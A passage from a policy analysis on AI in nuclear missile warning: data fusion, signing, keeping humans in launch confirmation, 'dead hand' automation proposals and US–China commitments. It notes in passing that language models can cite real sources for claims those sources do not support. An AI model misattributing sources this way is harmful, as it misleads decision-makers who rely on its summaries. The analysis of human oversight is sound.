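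| Alarms for faulty sensors | Broken or badly adjusted equipment | None while the sensor works | The alarms can themselves be false |

A large digital signature can delay a message on a slow emergency link. At 2,400 bits per second, a common modern signature of 64 bytes takes about 0.2 seconds to send. The smallest signature in the main quantum-resistant standard that the US government adopted in 2024 is 2,420 bytes and would take about eight seconds. A 32-byte code based on a shared secret key would take only 0.1 seconds, but any receiver able to check such a code could also forge one.

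Fusion complicates digital signing because it changes the data. A sensor's signature covers only its original report, so it can't verify a track that software has calculated from several reports. The fusion software has to sign its own result and attach the original signed reports. Without those reports, the display can confirm only that the result came from the fusion software.

If a genuine warning fails its signature check because a certificate has expired, discarding it could cause a missed attack. A safer design would show the message as unverified and prompt the crew to call the sensor site. A 30-second call would use a quarter of the two minutes allowed for assessment in the earlier timetable. That delay may be acceptable for an intercontinental missile, but it would be a serious problem for one launched from a nearby submarine.

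Storage is a smaller problem. DIU's upper figure for normal traffic, 30 megabytes a minute, adds up to about 16 terabytes a year, which fits on a few ordinary disks. Raw sensor output would take up far more space, but engineers could keep all of it for a short period and save the data around each alert permanently.

Individual statements need to keep their source labels when software or a person rewrites a report. If two sentences in a summary both cite satellite report 118, a program can recognise that they describe one observation. The labels also give a reviewer a source to check, which the readers of the report on the Chinese ship apparently lacked. They don't guarantee that the summary is faithful, because a language model can attach a real source to a claim the source does not support.

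Sending satellite and radar data through separate channels protects the comparison between them only if the channels don't share software, keys or administrators. If they share an administrator, an intruder with that person's password could alter both sets of data. Full separation is expensive, and it slows routine repairs because engineers have to update each channel separately.

An alarm for faulty sensors can check a satellite's readings against the known positions of stars, or a radar's against the known orbits of satellites. It should identify the affected equipment and the reports crews should distrust. During a crisis, however, officers might interpret a sudden fault as sabotage before an attack, as NORAD reportedly did during the Cold War. The alarm therefore needs to distinguish a known technical fault from an unexplained loss of data, and crews need a rule that neither counts as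 a second confirmation of a launch.

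## How far confirmation should be automated

Software already detects, sorts and matches missile reports, with little objection. The dispute is mainly about validation, the decision to treat a reported launch as real. Many analysts want AI to prepare the evidence and people to make that decision. Others would keep AI away from at least one of the two types of sensor, so that its mistakes can't affect both. A few want faster machines or even an automatic response. Another group would remove the deadline for confirmation by giving up launch on warning.

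### AI prepares the evidence and people confirm

Agahi gives one of the clearest recent versions of this view in a piece published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington campaign group. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches, but that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that AI may lack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) supports uses such as planning and predicting equipment maintenance needs, provided that people keep the critical decisions.

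Some opponents of AI in nuclear command still want better data fusion. Maness (2025), a retired US Air Force colonel, wants to keep AI out of a president's nuclear decisions and spend the money on "human-centric enhancements", including improved intelligence fusion. He does not say whether AI should do the fusing.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the President, did not go as far as this group. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the commission recommended in 2021 that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Authorisation comes after confirmation, so a government could follow that advice and still let a machine confirm an attack.

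This division of work suits the available data, since engineers can test software on many real missile tracks but no real nuclear attacks. But people may approve whatever the software shows them, as many did in the cockpit experiments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) interviewed 32 experts for a study prompted by the concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" if new technology makes the information unreliable. Human confirmation therefore adds little unless crews also get separate sensor readings, time and the authority to refuse.

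### Keeping one channel free of AI

The case for excluding AI is strongest for language models. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* endorses a warning that they are "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in nuclear decision-making. This objection would rule out a chatbot that summarises intelligence for a warning conference, but it is weaker against a program that only separates real satellite tracks from false ones, because engineers can measure how often such a program is wrong.

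The association also objects to the Pentagon's plan to connect nuclear and conventional command systems. If an adversary attacked a conventional network during a war, American officers could mistake this for an attack on the nuclear arsenal. A fusion engine that served both missile defence and nuclear warning would bring the same risk to launch confirmation.

A less restrictive design would confine AI to one type of sensor. Machine learning could sort the satellite tracks, while the radars kept conventional software and crews who reported their own confidence. A flaw in the AI model would then be unlikely to produce a matching radar alert. To keep the radars independent of the model, engineers would have to restrict cueing and displays as well as the radar software.

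The main objection to excluding AI altogether is that crews may be unable to keep up with the volume of data and end up relying on a crude summary. Excluding AI also doesn't guarantee independence, since ordinary computers caused the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Confining AI to the satellites answers most of the objection about volume, because the satellites produce the most tracks to sort. Engineers also have a large archive of real launches for training.

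### Faster machines and automatic responses

In 2019 two American defence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand", an AI that can make launch decisions at computer speed, to back up its deterrent. According to Reader Supported News' essay *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, they reason that new weapons have shortened the time between detecting an attack and the last moment at which a president can order retaliation, and that if this time shrinks further, the United States might lose its ability to strike back. The essay accepts that the time has shrunk but rejects their solution.

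Proposals to automate nuclear retaliation would also automate confirmation, though people usually discuss them as proposals about launch. To respond before the missiles land, a machine must first determine that they are real. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly avoids having to do this by waiting for nuclear explosions.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) provides evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible. The study gave British members of parliament and members of the public a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A threat to start a nuclear war is normally hard to believe because the country making it would suffer retaliation, but automation removes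 the person who might decide not to carry it out.

Schwartz and Horowitz present this as a danger, not a recommendation. Their scenario concerns a threat to use nuclear weapons first, so it does not test whether automatic retaliation deters an attack. Their study also measures survey responses, which may differ from what a government would do in a war.

An automatic threat is credible because nobody can stop the response, but that also makes a false alarm much more dangerous. At the earlier illustrative rate of one double false alarm in 260 years, a machine that fired on every double alarm would have an 11 percent chance of starting a war by mistake within 30 years. If 1 percent of the satellite false alarms also triggered the radar, the chance would be 95 percent. A system that waited for explosions would avoid most of this risk, but it would not save the silo-based missiles that supporters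 of launch on warning worry about losing.

Some supporters of a strong nuclear arsenal also oppose automatic launch. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, concludes that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. He still wants the Pentagon to use AI to study how conflicts escalate. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with former US officials, argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. If so, the benefit of automation depends on the country, and a leader who fears losing command in an enemy first strike has more reason to automate.

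Automation could also be limited to confirming a launch, with the president still deciding how to respond. Software could confirm the launch by default unless an officer objected within, say, 30 seconds, which would give the president a little more time. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* separately proposes using AI to help a president with only minutes to decide by comparing the military effects and civilian harm of different responses. Such a tool might improve the choice of response, but it would not make the warning more reliable.

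The Pentagon shows little sign of moving towards automatic launch. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise argues that armed forces are adopting AI quickly, but not for nuclear decisions. Neither point settles how far confirmation should be automated, because AI used for intelligence analysis can affect what a president believes about an attack.

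### Giving up launch on warning

A country that committed to not firing until nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory would have much less need for fast confirmation, because it would learn that a report of incoming missiles was false when nothing landed. The late William Perry, a former US defence secretary, called for an end to launch on warning, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has campaigned for the same. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, but kept the capability.

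Horowitz (2026) offers indirect support, arguing that governments confident in their ability to retaliate after a first strike are less likely to use AI in ways that cause escalation "at machine speed". If he is right, protecting submarines and communications could reduce the pressure to automate, though he does not call for an end to launch on warning.

Critics reply that a country could lose much of its force by waiting. The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman missiles in fixed silos, and an attack could destroy most of them. Its submarines at sea can carry more warheads than those silos hold, but an order to fire still has to reach them, and an attack could kill the president or cut the communication links. *Nukes and AI* also raises the possibility that AI could one day make submarines easier to find by making the oceans "transparent". Rival governments also could not verify a promise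 to wait, because the missiles could still launch quickly.

These objections show why a government would need survivable weapons and communications before it gave up the option. They make a weaker case for automating confirmation, because a faster assessment gains a minute or two at most.

Even without launch on warning, launches would still need to be confirmed quickly so that crews could warn people to take shelter and missile defences could fire before a warhead arrives. President Trump announced a large expansion of those defences, the "Golden Dome", in January 2025, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The armed forces would probably still buy fast fusion software for missile defence, and its output could reach the people who advise the president on retaliation.

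### Departures from procedure

In "Salvific User Error" (*Survival*, April–May 2026), Nathan Orlando gives another reason for keeping people involved: departures from procedure have helped to prevent nuclear war. The bookseller Hugendubel (2026) describes the essay's subject as "the crucial role human judgement has played in averting the use of nuclear weapons".

Petrov's judgement in 1983 is the obvious example. Another is from that November, when Soviet air units in eastern Europe went on alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response. A later US government review found that the officers involved had acted on instinct rather than informed guidance.

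Departures from procedure can also do harm. Before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders reportedly ignored repeated alerts that their intelligence needed checking. A machine that enforced the procedure might have prevented that error, but it might also have overridden Petrov's judgment.

One solution is to give people more freedom to stop a confirmation than to create one. Suppose two officers must both accept a warning, and each would wrongly accept 10 percent of false warnings. If their errors were independent, only 1 percent of false warnings would pass. However, real attacks would also go unconfirmed more often. If each officer wrongly rejected 5 percent of real attacks, about 10 percent would go unconfirmed.

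How much that drawback matters depends on policy. One officer's mistaken doubt could cause a country that relies on launch on warning to lose its silo-based missiles, while a country prepared to wait would lose only time. The two officers would also need separate evidence, since a shared computer aid could mislead them both.

### A division of labour, task by task

The column next to the tasks shows how a warning centre could divide the work if AI prepared the evidence and people confirmed it. The other columns show what would change.

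| Task | AI prepares, people confirm | With an AI-free radar channel | With more automation | Without launch on warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort satellite tracks | AI ranks the tracks, and a crew can see those it doubts | No change | Software discards doubtful tracks | No change |
| Produce radar tracks | AI may help the radar crew | Conventional software only, with no AI cue that lowers the threshold | AI directs the radar and sets its threshold | No change |
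| Match reports | AI proposes matches and keeps each sensor's reading visible | Fixed rules make the matches | AI merges the reports into one result | No change |
| Search launch notices and intelligence | AI finds relevant items and labels their sources | A person searches | AI adds them to the score | More time to telephone and ask |
| Validate the launch | An officer compares the sensors and confirms or refuses | A separate officer also judges the radar data without seeing the AI's result | The launch counts as confirmed unless someone objects in 30 seconds | The officer has no retaliation deadline |
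| Assess the attack | NORAD's commander judges, with AI as one source | No change | The commander receives a machine assessment and may object | The commander can wait for reports of explosions |
| Decide on retaliation | The president decides | No change | The president decides, or a machine does in the "dead hand" version | The president decides after explosions |

Suppose a submarine-launched missile lands 12 minutes after launch, a radar detects it after two minutes, and carrying out a launch order takes four. The president must then decide by the eighth minute, which leaves six minutes for the crew to confirm the launch and the president to decide. Faster confirmation gives the president more of those six minutes but doesn't increase the total.

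Barrett and colleagues assumed that officers need an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm. The illustrative results below assume that the chance of exposing a false alarm stays the same from second to second.

| Arrangement | Time for confirmation after radar contact | Time left for the president | False alarms still unexposed when confirmation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fusion in 5 seconds, then 90 seconds of human checks | 1 min 35 s | 4 min 25 s | 64% |
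| AI-free radar channel with 2 minutes of checks | 2 min | 4 min | 56% |
| AI fusion in 5 seconds, then confirmation by default after 30 seconds | 35 s | 5 min 25 s | 85% |
| No launch on warning, with checks until the expected impact | 10 min | No deadline before impact | 6%, until nothing lands |

Automatic confirmation gives the president about a minute more than human confirmation does, but many more false alarms would reach the president labelled as confirmed. The president could use the extra minute to ask questions, though the answers would have to come from the same crew that would otherwise have confirmed the launch.

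AI could change these figures by helping officers find errors sooner. If it halved the average time to find an error to 1.75 minutes, 95 seconds of fusion and checking would leave 40 percent of false alarms undetected, fewer than in the arrangement without AI. Confirmation by default would still leave 72 percent undetected. AI is therefore more useful here for improving checks than for shortening them.

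### What governments have promised

Most public commitments cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the confirmation of an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) discusses the 2024 agreement between the United States and China and describes a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. Both steps come after confirmation, so a government could let software confirm an attack with no human check and still keep such a promise, as long as a person gave the order to fire.

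More governments have promised to keep nuclear use under human control. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly done so. By July 2026, the Arms Control Association listed statements by seven, all except Israel and North Korea. The association also found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. SIPRI likewise found that governments have not clearly defined which actions must remain under human oversight.

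The association also quotes the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop, which concerns weapons that need an operator's authorisation to engage specific targets. The definition doesn't cover what a person must do to confirm a missile launch.

| Commitment | Wording on human control | Does it cover confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Probably, since confirmation informs the decision |
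| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | No |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No, this wording concerns carrying out an order |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | People take "ultimate responsibility" and control the relevant weapons | Not clearly |
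| US report to the nuclear treaty conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions | Partly |
| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays a "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

The word "informing" makes the 2022 joint paper much broader than the Biden–Xi statement. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, used similar wording. In 2026 the Trump administration kept "informing" and added "in all cases", but left out "all actions critical to". The later version might allow software to do the validation as long as a person was involved somewhere in the warning process. No published rule explains the change, so it may only be a matter of drafting.

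Section 1638 is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action. It sets no test that a fusion system must pass.

Britain's strategy applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it leaves room for AI in warning. Britain's broader commitment comes from the joint paper. France repeated that joint commitment in its 2026 treaty report, under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is reasonable, but Russia's own phrase "decisive role" is no clearer.

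The broadest demand came from the UN General Assembly. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), it voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI. In American usage these systems include missile warning, so the text would cover confirmation. The resolution does not bind governments. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, but not China.

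A separate resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 to 5, with the United States and Russia again voting against it. It set up informal talks in Geneva. In December 2026, ETV Bharat reported that 75 countries at a review conference of the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons had called for full human control and warned about AI in nuclear command. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the conference.

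### What the United States and China have agreed

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the 2024 Biden–Xi agreement as one to keep AI "out of the command and control of nuclear weapons". The agreed wording is narrower and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement still mattered because earlier talks that year had gone badly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the agreement showed the two governments "could actually do something on AI".

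Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares their governments' accounts. The Chinese account included the principle that AI "must be kept under human control", while the American account announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The arrangements include no means of enforcing or verifying them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026) note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

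The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both sides wanted a human involved before any "major military operation". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

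Neither account mentions missile warning. Confirming a launch is not itself a military operation, so even Bessent's version would not clearly require a person to do it.

Two security specialists had already proposed more precise rules in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their ideas. Melanie Sisson, an American, wants only people to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes banning autonomous attacks on those systems. He also wants a shared definition of human control, so that the two governments can't use the same words for different amounts of automation.

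These proposals would help protect warning data from attack. A shared definition would also need to specify what a person must do to confirm a launch. For example, it could require a person to compare at least two separate sensor readings before any launch counts as confirmed.

### Running AI without authority

A warning centre could test a fusion system by running it on live data while the centre's crews worked without seeing the results. Engineers would later compare the system's answers with the crews' answers and with what happened. This would show whether the software loses track of real missiles, how often it counts one missile as two, and whether its confidence scores are calibrated.

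Parallel running would provide much less evidence about the rarest errors than about common ones. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system falsely confirms an attack less than once every ten years on average, engineers would need about 30 years of operation without such an error. They could shorten the test by replaying the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but a system that passed known cases might still fail on a new one. Parallel running can therefore support using AI to sort tracks, but not letting it confirm an attack alone.

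A second test would measure how often officers accept wrong fused assessments. Supervisors could give them a mixture of correct and wrong assessments on an isolated training system. If officers accepted five of 50 wrong assessments, their true acceptance rate would probably lie between 3 and 22 percent. That would be clear evidence that they did better than Skitka's students. But the result might not carry over to a real crisis, when officers are frightened and know that their answer matters.

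### Publishing false-alarm rates

NORAD could resume publishing its annual conference totals and add the number of false alarms that affected both satellites and radars. Outside researchers could then check whether new software had reduced false alarms, and whether the two types of sensor had become more likely to fail together.

The armed forces have a reason to keep detailed figures secret, because an adversary might learn from them a sensor's detection thresholds or the conditions that cause it to make errors. Annual totals released after a few years would reveal much less. Governments could also give the more sensitive figures to independent reviewers with security clearance.

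Serious false alarms are too rare to reveal shared faults quickly, but false tracks are much more common. The Space Force's figure of 6,500 potential missile events a month is 78,000 a year. If one in 2,600 had a matching false radar track, engineers would find about 30 such pairs a year. These minor errors might have different causes from those that produce a convincing false attack, so finding few pairs would be encouraging but not conclusive.

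### Sharing launch notices

A notice of a planned launch can explain a missile that sensors have correctly detected. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. The agreement is separate from New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February 2026.

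China is not part of that agreement, but it notified the United States before its 2024 missile test in the Pacific. The Pentagon welcomed the notice and asked for a regular arrangement. China carried out another Pacific test in July 2026, according to Perry World House. Perry World House also argues that AI and nuclear weapons together may offer more room for cooperation than either subject alone.

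Launch notices would be more useful in a standard digital form that warning software could match with a track. Automatic delivery to the warning centre could prevent a repeat of 1995, when Norway's notice never reached the radar crew. The software should still compare the missile's path with the notice, because an attacker could announce a test to disguise a real strike.

Sharing sensor data would go further. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would exchange information on missile launches, but it never opened. A 1971 agreement already requires the two governments to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war.

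The planned US–China incident channel could serve a similar purpose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. For missile warning, a suitable threshold might be any false alarm that made one side raise the readiness of its nuclear forces, because the other side could detect that change and mistake it for preparation to attack.
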